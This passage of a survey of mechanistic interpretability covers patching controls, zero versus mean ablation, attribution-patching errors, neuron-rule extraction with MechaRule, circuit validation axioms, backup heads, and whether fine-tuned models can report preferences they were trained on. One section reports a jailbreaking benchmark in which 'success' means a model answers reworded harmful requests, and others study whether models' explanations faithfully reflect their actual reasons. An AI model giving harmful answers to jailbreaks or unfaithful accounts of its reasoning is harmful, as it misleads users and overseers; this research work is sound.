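The first test was a search for a few components that carry the recommendation's effect. In earlier work with a different kind of hint, the top 24 of 476 components reproduced 91% of the hint's effect on Qwen3-1.7B's answers, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same type in the same layers did. For the explanations, the ratio was 2.42, but on a separate set of questions it fell to 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. The effect there was also only 0.57 standard deviations, below the required 2, so the measurement may have been too noisy to find a real circuit. The control was weaker than the one in the first row of the table, because the random components matched the top ones in layer and type but not in general importance.

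The second test moved activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. On 40 questions, this shifted Qwen3-1.7B's readout by 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the recommendation itself. But activations from a run with a different recommendation shifted it by 0.189. If Δ_X and Δ_X′ are the shifts with the true and the different recommendation, then

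generic part = (Δ_X + Δ_X′) / 2 = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ 0.19

difference due to the recommendation = Δ_X′ − Δ_X = 0.189 − 0.194 = −0.005.

Nearly all of the shift was unrelated to the expert's recommendation. Eftekharizadeh traced it to misaligned prompts, which had caused activations from the expert sentence to be placed at words in the question. The corrected test used a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert reached no conclusion. The difference due to the recommendation was then −0.0017, with an uncertainty interval from −0.041 to 0.022. There was no sign that the recommendation had carried over, though an effect of a few per cent could not be ruled out.

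The third test recovered the recommendation from the activations. Eftekharizadeh modelled each activation *h* as the sum of an effect of the question, an effect *β* of the option the expert named, and noise. Subtracting two runs on the same question cancels the question's effect:

*h*(X′) − *h*(X) = *β*_X′ − *β*_X + noise.

The option effects estimated from some questions can therefore predict this difference for others. The predictions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in all four models (R-squared of 0.94 to 0.97), so the recommendation was almost perfectly readable at the point where the model gives its answer.

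To find out whether the explanation used this information, Eftekharizadeh intervened along the recovered direction *v*, a vector of length 1. One intervention erased the part of the activation along *v*, giving *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*. The other replaced that part with its value from the run in which the expert recommended X′. There were two null controls:

- a random direction drawn to match the overall spread of the activations
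- a direction fitted in the same way as the real one, but after randomly relabelling the options separately for each question.

To pass, the real direction had to have an effect distinguishable from zero, and the control's effect had to be less than half as large, with statistical confidence. The control's effect also had to be within 0.10 of zero, but this condition was very lenient, since the largest effect of any real direction was 0.0028.

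| Model | Clearest effect of the real direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | No effect to explain |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0001, from replacement | Tiny, and failed most comparisons with the controls |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0028, from erasure | Scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0005, from replacement | Passed, but with unequal edits |

Of the three main models, Llama-3.2-3B came closest to passing. Its R-squared was 0.955, and erasing the recovered direction had a larger effect than erasing the random one in all three repetitions. With only the random control, a researcher might have concluded that the explanation drew on the expert's recommendation. The scrambled control showed that the fitting procedure could produce most of the effect without the correct labels.

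Eftekharizadeh also checked the size of each edit. Erasing a direction removes only the part of the activation that lies along it, so two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. For an activation of (3, 0.1), erasing the first axis removes 3 and erasing the second removes 0.1. In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical scrambled edit was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real one, so edit size doesn't explain this failure. The random direction's edits were about 1.9 times the size of the real ones.

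The scrambled control is strict, however. Its directions combine real differences between runs whose recommendations differed, so erasing one may also remove some information about the recommendation. The real direction also had a reliably larger effect than the scrambled one in two of the three repetitions. Some of the effect may therefore have been specific to the recommendation, but not enough to meet the standard.

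### The model that passed

In Eftekharizadeh's tests, Llama-3.2-1B met the standard when the recommendation was replaced, but not when it was erased. The replacement effect was 0.00047, about 0.05% of the effect of changing the expert sentence, and it passed against both controls in all three repetitions.

Eftekharizadeh's first reservation is that the real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the random ones, so their size could explain their larger effect. The scrambled edits were about 37% as large as the real ones and produced 16% to 23% of the real effect. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, scrambled edits as large as the real ones would have produced roughly 40% to 65% of that effect, so it is unclear whether the model would still have passed.

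Second, changing the recommendation from X to X′ also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer under discussion. The model could be responding to that disagreement rather than to the option named. Controlling the size of the edits would not separate these possibilities. A new experiment would have to vary the recommended option while keeping agreement fixed.

### What a failed control leaves open

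A failed control means that use of the cause is "not established" for the pathway tested, but the explanation may still have access to the cause. The third test edited one direction at one token, and the model might represent the recommendation in a form that this edit misses. The expert sentence also stays in the prompt while the model explains itself, so the model could read it there without relying on the edited token. Changing the recommendation slightly changed the predicted first word of the explanation, although this could again be a response to the expert's disagreement.

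The choice of layer may have made a positive result less likely. Eftekharizadeh used the layer where the recommendation was easiest to recover, which was the second or third in each model. Information from the prompt is often easiest to read soon after it enters the network, but the model may use it much later. Choosing the layer where an intervention works best would have made a false positive more likely, since a large effect can appear by chance when many layers are tested.

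Models that had resisted the expert's advice were still asked why they had chosen X, so the results mix explanations of real choices with justifications of answers the models never gave.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

How researchers remove a component can affect how important it appears. A component's activation is the sum of its average over many inputs and its deviation from that average on the current input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the model can do without the component entirely, and mean ablation tests whether the model needs the component's information about the current input.

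Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a case where setting neurons (single units in the network) to zero and replacing their activations with other values gave different results. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin, the score of the right option minus that of the wrong one, by 27%. Setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect, so the selected neurons passed a standard control. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with averages, or with values from other capital questions, had almost no effect.

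The neurons' activations barely changed from one question to another, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model evidently relied on this steady signal, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital. Comparing them with random neurons shows only that they matter more than most. A control that tests whether their content matters would keep the same neurons but take their values from a different question.

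In many models, it makes little difference whether researchers use zero ablation or mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much each method reduced grammatical accuracy. The correlation between the two sets of drops was between 0.988 and 0.999 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, as expected, because their average activations are close to zero. It was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero.

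A null control is needed even when the methods agree. In the same grammar experiments, mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but ablating random units the same way lowered it by 5.82%. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much clearer difference for five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing them lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, compared with about 6 for five random heads.

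### Attribution patching and exact patching

Attribution patching treats the network as linear, so its estimates can differ from the exact effects that activation patching measures where the network's response is nonlinear. Let *M*(*a*) be the model's output score as a function of one component's activation *a*, and let *δ* be the change that patching would make to *a*. Suppose *M*(*a*) = *a*² and patching raises *a* from 1 to 2. The output rises from 1 to 4, an effect of 3, but multiplying the slope at *a* = 1 by *δ* gives an estimate of 2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a correction for curvature, ½*M*″(*a*)*δ*², which equals 1 here and removes the error. In a real network, *M*″ is a matrix of second derivatives, but the correction can be calculated with one extra backward pass. A single correction can overshoot when *δ* is large, so Zhang and Wang also divide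 the change into several smaller steps.

The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the one about Mary and John at the shop, and the factual task is completing statements of fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
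| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Plain attribution patching had errors ranging from 7.4% to 68.7% across all 14 combinations of model and task. The correction often worked well on the name task but removed less than a tenth of the error in the two factual examples above. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the curvature that their method corrects, but the two factual examples suggest that other sources can account for most of it.

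Such errors can change which components researchers include in a circuit. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its exact effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Researchers who kept only the top 20 estimates would have left it out. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the curvature correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In the *a*² example it is ½. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components tested in Pythia-410M. The flagged components included 89% of all those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for deciding which are wrong.

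Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a given prompt share the same sign, so they measured a sample of components and shifted the remaining estimates by the median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computation to check only the largest estimates. When they learned each component's typical error from earlier prompts, the error in its average effect on factual completion fell by 75% to 79%. This larger reduction applies to average effects, but explaining one loan decision requires a component's effect on that application.

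Adding up what each component contributes to the output can be even less reliable. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) did this for two reward models, which score answers and are used to train language models. The rank correlation between a component's contribution and its exact patching effect averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. In one comparison, the largest contributor was in the last layer, while the component with the largest patching effect was in the first. Early components can contribute little directly but affect everything that follows. These averages come from only three pairs of answers per model, so they show that the measures can disagree, but not how often. The topic weights for economic forecasts may contain similar errors.

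Subtracting a null control's effect cannot correct the errors in these approximations, because the estimates for the real intervention and the control could be wrong by different amounts. Researchers need to measure both effects exactly, at least for the components their conclusion depends on.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even exact interventions may not identify a single circuit. In networks small enough to check every candidate, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found multiple circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly and several algorithms that matched the internal computation equally well.

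Yavuz found related results in three small language models. Asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the models correctly answered "Scar". Yavuz then patched 12 neurons with activations from a question about who the main character is, and the answer changed to "Simba". The same procedure reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, while patching random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two non-overlapping groups of the 12 neurons could each reverse the preference alone. This happened more often when the model initially had only a small preference for the right answer.

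Activations from an unrelated question also weakened the preference for the right answer, typically about half as much as activations from the matching question did. A content-matched control can therefore separate the general disturbance from the effect that depends on the matching question. But if two groups of neurons both pass, the control doesn't help choose between them.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different circuits that perform the name task. After finding one circuit, they penalised the search for reusing its connections. This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each was 100% accurate with every connection outside it set to zero. Removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though more than nine-tenths of the other circuit remained. Two almost entirely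 different circuits therefore passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

These results show what each circuit can do alone, which may differ from what it does in the intact model. The search optimised circuits to work with everything else switched off, an unfamiliar condition for the network. The circuits had more in common than the low overlap suggests. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared every time, but those 11 alone were enough for over 90% accuracy. Yet when Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each order that did not include the three most important connections.

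Ordinary choices of method can also produce very different circuits. For the name task in GPT-2, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested 15,840 combinations of seven choices, including the type of ablation and the measure of success. Fewer than half (7,561) produced a usable circuit. Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement of where the behaviour is located and how many components it involves, like one a company might file with a regulator. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late ones.

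Fixing the measure of success reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. When Mahale ignored circuit size in the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, it fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. This null control shows that the discovered circuits contain real information, but not which of two conflicting statements is correct.

It is also unclear how often different circuits represent different computations. In Mahale's study, the median overlap between circuits was 4%, and their functional agreement was barely above chance. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* about 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was to copy a common or rare token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits had different connections, but those found with common tokens also worked on rare ones and vice versa. In all but the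 smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The tests detected the difference in six models where direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Insensitive tests are therefore a less likely explanation for their finding of a single mechanism in the Pythia models.

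The two studies may be compatible. Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method fixed and varied the inputs, whereas Mahale varied the method, and the two studies used different tasks. Running each circuit on the other's inputs, as Makou and colleagues did, can show when two circuits are versions of the same mechanism. Even if the circuits are different mechanisms, both may be real. A bank that found a circuit leading from income to approval would have evidence that income can produce the approval, but the model might also have a separate circuit for the guarantor.

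## Written rules tested by switching off neurons and circuits

A list of circuit components means little to a loan officer, so some researchers describe what the components do in words or symbols, for example "these neurons raise the approval score when income is high". They then switch the components off and check whether the output changes on the inputs the description covers.

### Arithmetic as a collection of simple rules

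Much of this work uses arithmetic, where the right answer is known and rules are easy to write. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the right answers, and most of them followed simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 was most active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range, including the right answer, 158. Other neurons responded to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little to the score for 158, and together they give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

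To test the rules, the researchers set all the neurons that followed a given rule to zero. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell from 95% by about 29 percentage points on average, and it fell less on problems that didn't fit. The model still solved many of the problems that fitted the rule, because some neurons missed problems that fitted their rule and neurons following other rules still supported the right answer.

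The rules explained the model's mistakes less well. Problems the model got wrong matched more of the neurons' rules, on average, than problems it got right, but the total boost to the right answer was slightly smaller when the model got the problem wrong. A rule such as "result between 150 and 180" leaves out the size of the boost.

### How MechaRule finds rules and neurons

Nikankin and colleagues chose their types of rule by hand. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, automated most of the process with a method called MechaRule. It has four stages:

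1. A language model compares examples on which the tested model succeeded and failed. It proposes simple yes-or-no properties that might separate them, such as "the result is between 175 and 200". A rule-learning program combines these into if–then rules that predict success.
2. For each rule, the method picks a varied sample of examples that fit the rule and examples that don't. It then uses a gradient-based estimate, similar to attribution patching, to shortlist neurons.
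3. It ablates the shortlisted neurons in groups to find single neurons that change the outcome.
4. For each of these neurons, it learns a new rule that predicts which examples change when that neuron is ablated.

Take the rule "subtraction with a result between 150 and 180". Suppose researchers choose 64 problems that fit it and 64 that don't, all of which the model answers correctly. They replace one neuron's activation with its average, and the model now gets 40 of the fitting problems and 4 of the others wrong. The flip rates are

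*δ*₊ = 40/64 ≈ 0.63 and *δ*₋ = 4/64 ≈ 0.06.

The neuron's strength is the larger of the two rates, 0.63, and its selectivity is the difference between them, 0.56. Stage 4 might show that a narrower rule, such as "result between 160 and 175", better predicts the neuron's effect.

MechaRule keeps a neuron if its strength could plausibly be 0.2 or more. It records selectivity but does not require it, so some neurons it finds are not specific to any rule. In Qwen2-7B, ablating one early-layer neuron made at least 97% of the correct answers wrong, whether or not the problems fitted the rule.

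Ablating neurons in groups saves time. If ablating a group has little effect, the method rules out all its neurons at once. Otherwise, it splits the group in half and tests each half. Finding one strong neuron among 1,024 this way takes about 20 tests. The method will miss a neuron whose effect disappears when the others in its group are ablated too.

### What MechaRule found

The main tests used three models and two tasks. The first task was arithmetic with numbers from 0 to 299. The second was jailbreaking, where the model received reworded harmful requests and "success" meant that it gave a harmful answer. The last two columns show how many successes and failures were reversed by ablating at least one of the neurons found.

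| Task and model | Success rate | Neurons found | Neurons with an accurate rule | Successes reversed | Failures reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| Arithmetic, GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |
| Jailbreaking, Qwen2-7B | 9.6% | 120 | 49 | 97.6% | 28.7% |
| Jailbreaking, Qwen2-1.5B | 6.6% | 199 | 81 | 100% | 32.5% |
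| Jailbreaking, GPT-J-6B | 2.7% | 945 | 28 | 100% | 17.3% |

A rule counted as "accurate" if its predictions had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the actual changes on new examples, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. Only 399 of the 1,749 neurons had an accurate rule, and a rule could qualify even if it applied to as few as 0.5% of the examples. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports a similar split in another part of the network, where fairly simple rules approximated some internal features but others were hard to describe concisely.

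The high percentages for reversed successes are less impressive than they look, because each example counts if any one neuron reverses it. If 20 neurons each reversed a random fifth of the answers, about 99% of the answers would be reversed by at least one of them. In practice, different neurons reverse some of the same answers, but MechaRule found between 40 and 945 neurons per run. Similarly, ablating each of 135 neurons in turn gives Qwen2-7B 135 more chances to correctly answer a problem it got wrong. To use this as a repair, someone would have to know in advance which neuron to switch off.

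Sovrano and colleagues also tried other ways of splitting the examples in the early stages. The full method produced accurate rules for 399 neurons. Grouping the examples by similar activations, without any rule, produced them for 342, and starting from rules learned on shuffled labels produced them for 124. Real rules therefore helped the search, though not much more than similar activations did. Even a meaningless starting rule can lead to an accurate final one, because stage 4 learns from what the ablations changed.

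To measure how many influential neurons its search missed, the MechaRule paper ablated every shortlisted neuron individually for one starting rule in each of ten comparisons. The search used 2.14% as many ablations and found 791 of the 1,198 influential neurons (66%), including 129 of the 133 strongest. It found only 25 of the 226 neurons whose ablation turned failures into successes.

The results also depend on how the ablation is done. When Sovrano and colleagues replaced activations with values the model had actually produced, instead of averages, the number of Qwen2-7B arithmetic neurons with any rule fell from 135 to 50. In the main tests they intervened only while the model wrote its answer, so they could not detect neurons that matter only while it reads the question. On a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, they found no reliable neurons until they also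 intervened during reading.

### Predicting when an ablation matters

Sovrano and colleagues describe their evidence as showing "necessity under ablation, not sufficiency, uniqueness, or minimality". If ablating a neuron breaks the answers that fit a rule but few other answers, the model needs that neuron for those answers, at least under that kind of ablation. But the rule may still explain little about how the model reaches them.

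The two loan programs show why. Suppose researchers force the income check to return "low" in both. In the parallel program, an applicant with a high income and no guarantor loses the loan, while one who also has a guarantor keeps it. The sequential program goes on to check for a guarantor, so the same applicants lose the loan. The rule "the decision changes if income is high and there is no guarantor" is accurate for both programs, but it doesn't distinguish them and isn't the rule either one uses to approve loans.

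Arithmetic has the same ambiguity. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) lists several rival accounts of how language models calculate. In one account, the model uses one path to estimate the rough size of the result and another to work out the exact digits. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could belong to the first path or to a loose collection of heuristics, and ablating it could make the model fail the same problems in either case.

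Naganna and colleagues also tested neurons by moving their activations between problems. They identified neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code. When the model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied those neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, which is good evidence that the neurons carry what the model needs to write the answer. But the neurons came from layer 16 onwards, where a probe can already read the answer, so the copied activations may have contained the answer rather than the method for calculating it.

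### Checking a description one step at a time

A stricter approach is to write a program that describes the whole network and check every step. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) sets out axioms for doing this.

Divide the network into parts, and write one step *h_i* of the description for each part. Let *T_i* be the network's activations after part *i*, and *H_i* the description's result after step *i*, when the description has run on its own from the start. The comparison needs two translators. The first, *α_i*, turns activations into symbols, such as "income is high", and the second, *γ_i*, turns symbols back into activations. The four main axioms are:

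1. **Prefix equivalence:** *α_i*(*T_i*) = *H_i*. The description, run from the start, gives the same symbols as the network's activations.
2. **Component equivalence:** *α_i*(*T_i*) = *h_i*(*α_(i−1)*(*T_(i−1)*)). Each step gives the right symbols when its input comes from the network.
3. **Prefix replaceability:** inserting *γ_i*(*H_i*) into the network after part *i* leaves its final output unchanged.
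4. **Component replaceability:** the same holds when only part *i* is replaced by step *h_i*.

A description of a trained network is unlikely to be perfect, so each axiom allows an error rate *ε*, the share of inputs on which it may fail. The first two axioms compare internal results, and the last two compare outputs. Testing steps separately isn't enough, because small errors can build up. When Palumbo and colleagues randomly changed 1% of the symbols produced by the first step of one description, the component test results for the later steps stayed the same, but the prefix test results got worse.

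They applied the axioms to a small transformer trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. A 2-SAT formula is made of clauses, each with two variables or their negations joined by "or". The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false values for the variables makes every clause true. For example, "(*a* or *b*) and (*b* or not *c*)" is satisfiable because both clauses are true when *a* is true and *b* and *c* are false. Adding clauses can make a formula impossible to satisfy. For example, no values of *a* and *b* satisfy all four of "*a* or *b*", "*a* or not *b*", "not *a* or *b*" and "not *a* or not *b*".

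The transformer classified formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables as satisfiable or unsatisfiable with 99.76% accuracy. Its first layer grouped the symbols into clauses. In its second layer, only 34 of 512 neurons had a meaningful effect on the answer, and all 34 pushed it towards "satisfiable". Each responded to formulas that are true under particular settings of the variables. The network had learned something close to trying all 32 possible settings and answering "satisfiable" if any of them worked. Faster methods exist, but this one is practical with five variables.

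Palumbo and colleagues wrote two versions of the rules for the 34 neurons. In the simple version, a neuron is active if the formula holds under at least one setting on its list. The detailed version allows exceptions. For example, neuron 36 is active if the formula holds when only the first two variables are true, unless it also holds when only the second and fourth are true. This table gives upper limits on the error rates, with 95% confidence.

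| Axiom | Clauses | Neurons, detailed rules | Neurons, simple rules | Final answer, detailed rules | Final answer, simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

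The simple rules predicted which neurons were active less accurately but reproduced the network's answers better. Someone who tested only the outputs would therefore have chosen the less accurate description of the neurons.

Even the low replaceability errors for the neurons depended on a correction. The description treats a neuron as active if its activation is above 0.5, but Palumbo and colleagues inserted a value of 2 for every active neuron. Without this boost, the error rose to 24.9% with the detailed rules and 13.5% with the simple ones. In the description, one active neuron is enough to determine the answer, but the network's answer sometimes seems to depend on several moderately active ones.

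The result can also depend on the choice of translator. A sequential loan network might carry the guarantor's name in its activations without checking it. A powerful translator could do the check itself and output "guarantor: yes", so the description of the parallel program would appear to match the network. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a similar example and show that restricting translators to linear functions can expose the mismatch.

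Test results also depend on how closely the symbols have to match. Palumbo and colleagues tested an existing description of a network that adds numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. For one step, the description matched perfectly when they ignored differences that never affected later results, but it failed on every input when they compared the numbers rounded to one decimal place.

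### Turning a circuit into a sentence

Palumbo and colleagues wrote their descriptions as programs, which most people affected by a model's decisions could not read. Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, built a pipeline that explains a circuit in ordinary sentences, and applied it to GPT-2 on the name task about Mary and John. Activation patching identified six attention heads that accounted for 61.4% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. A language model then used details about these heads to write an explanation of one or two sentences, for example that GPT-2 chose "Mary" because one head directed 66.5% of its attention to her name.

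Mahale scored the heads in two ways. Let *L* be the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Then

sufficiency = (sum of the cited heads' contributions to *L*) / *L*

comprehensiveness = 1 − (*L* with the cited heads ablated) / *L*

| Heads cited | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six heads from patching | 100% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Heads chosen by attention | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
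| Six random heads | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Overall, the circuit did barely better than random heads, and ablating it did less damage than ablating them. Its perfect sufficiency is also doubtful. Adding up the six heads' contributions doesn't show that they could produce the answer alone, and the score was exactly 100% on every prompt even though the same heads accounted for 61.4% of the effect in patching. Mahale doesn't explain the difference, which could arise if the calculation capped scores at 100%.

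Neither score measures whether the sentences are accurate. An explanation could cite one head and describe its role wrongly without changing the scores for the six heads. Mahale also rated the sentences for quality, giving 99% to those from the language model and 60% to those from a fixed template. But the criteria were whether they mentioned heads, attention percentages, the prediction and both names, so a false sentence could meet all of them. The test was also narrow, with 50 prompts made from two sentence templates, one small model and no human readers.

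### When backup parts hide a cause

Mahale attributes the low comprehensiveness to backup mechanisms, and other work on the same task supports this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowers GPT-2's preference for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight other heads make up for most of the loss. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

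A backup that does nothing until the main part fails looks irrelevant in the intact model, so Gong and colleagues measure each component twice:

backup score = (effect of ablating it after removing the main heads) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

Ranking heads by this score separated the known backups from other heads. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.94, while the best method that examines only the intact model scored 0.67. When other sets of three heads were removed, with similar damage to the model, the ranking scored about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general.

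MechaRule can miss both members of a redundant pair because it keeps only neurons that matter individually. Backup components can also hide errors in a step-by-step description because, as Palumbo and colleagues point out, a wrong account of one component may have no visible effect if another does the same job.

Patching can also restore parts of a damaged run instead of damaging a working one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that this method can recover every branch of an OR gate, though not every branch of an AND gate.

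But the components that seem to take over may not be backups at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many were already working against the answer, and that ablation simply removes what they were responding to. They varied the strength *λ* of the main signal, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal, and found that another component's contribution to the answer often followed a straight line:

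contribution = *b* + *γλ*

If *b* = 1 and *γ* = −3, the component contributes −2 when the signal is normal and +1 when it is gone. Its response to the signal is the same in both cases, even though it appears to compensate for the loss. On a task of judging facts true or false, 68 of 81 components across four models had a reliable slope, 52 of them negative. On the name task in GPT-2, seven of the ten heads tested fit the line, all with negative slopes.

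The two accounts lead to different explanations of the same decision. Suppose a bank ablates the income circuit and the loan model still approves the applicant because a second circuit compensates. If the second circuit was a dormant backup that checked for a guarantor, the guarantor could have secured the loan without the high income. If it was a counterweight, it was lowering the approval score before the ablation, and the bank would be wrong to report it as a second reason for the approval.

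## Models trained on hidden preferences and asked to report them

Researchers can test an outsider's description of a loan model by switching off parts of the model. They can also test the model's own description if they know which rule it follows and the model could not have inferred that rule from general knowledge. A model that gives high income as its main reason for an approval may only be repeating what it learned about lending from its training text. If researchers have trained it to prefer applicants with low incomes, general knowledge would lead it to the wrong explanation.

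### An early test with rules about words

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, taught GPT-3 to label short strings of words as true or false using simple rules, such as "contains a digit". For ten rules, the fine-tuned model labelled more than 90% of new strings correctly. It did so even when the researchers altered the strings to catch a model that had learned a slightly different rule, for example by changing "paris" to "parisian". But when asked to state the rules in its own words, it never got one right. The researchers then trained it to state nine of the rules, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each rule. It still scored 0% on seven rules and exceeded 15% on only one.

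GPT-4 learned the rules from labelled examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. It correctly stated the three rules it followed best about 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3 on its own best three. However, the prompt that asked for the rule also contained labelled examples, so GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from those without knowing anything about its own labelling. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer in their test does not show that a model examined its own reasoning.

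### Teaching random preferences through choices

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, took the examples out of the prompt and replaced the true-or-false rules with numerical preferences. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Each character faced one kind of choice, between two options that always differed on the same five attributes. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos, and Thor chose between refrigerators.

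The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100. A positive weight means the character wants more of an attribute, and a negative weight means the character wants less. The character picks the option *o* with the higher utility:

*U*(*o*) = Σ *w_i* × (*o_i* − min_*i*) / (max_*i* − min_*i*)

Here *w_i* is the weight on attribute *i*, *o_i* is the option's value for that attribute, and min_*i* and max_*i* are the lowest and highest values in the attribute's range. The division puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. If ceilings range from 8 to 12 feet, an 11-foot ceiling counts as (11 − 8) / (12 − 8) = 0.75.

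Suppose Macbeth has the weights below and must choose between two condos. The last column multiplies each weight by the difference between the condos.

| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Condo B | Effect on *U*(A) − *U*(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −40 |
| Ceiling height | −30 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −15 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | +10 |
| Walkability | 50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +10 |
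| Quiet | −10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −5 |
| Total | | | | −40 |

Condo A is larger, brighter and quieter, with higher ceilings and a more walkable neighbourhood, so most people would choose it. Macbeth chooses B, mainly because his weights heavily penalise floor area. A model that relied on common sense would get both the choice and the explanation wrong.

The experiment had three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on 50 choices for each character, 5,000 in total. The training examples show which option the character chose but never mention a weight.
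2. Ask the model for 50 new choices per character and use logistic regression to estimate the weights it now uses. Freedman and Toni inferred the main reason for a choice in much the same way.
3. In separate conversations, show the model more pairs of options and ask how heavily it weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without stating its choice. Average the answers from ten such requests per character.

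The model made its choices and reported on them in separate conversations, so it could not infer the weights from its earlier choices. Plunkett and colleagues compared the reports with the weights the model used, not with the random target weights, because a faithful report describes what the model does, even where training failed to instil the intended preference.

### How well the reports matched the choices

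| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target weights and weights in use | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights in use and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights in use and the fine-tuned model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
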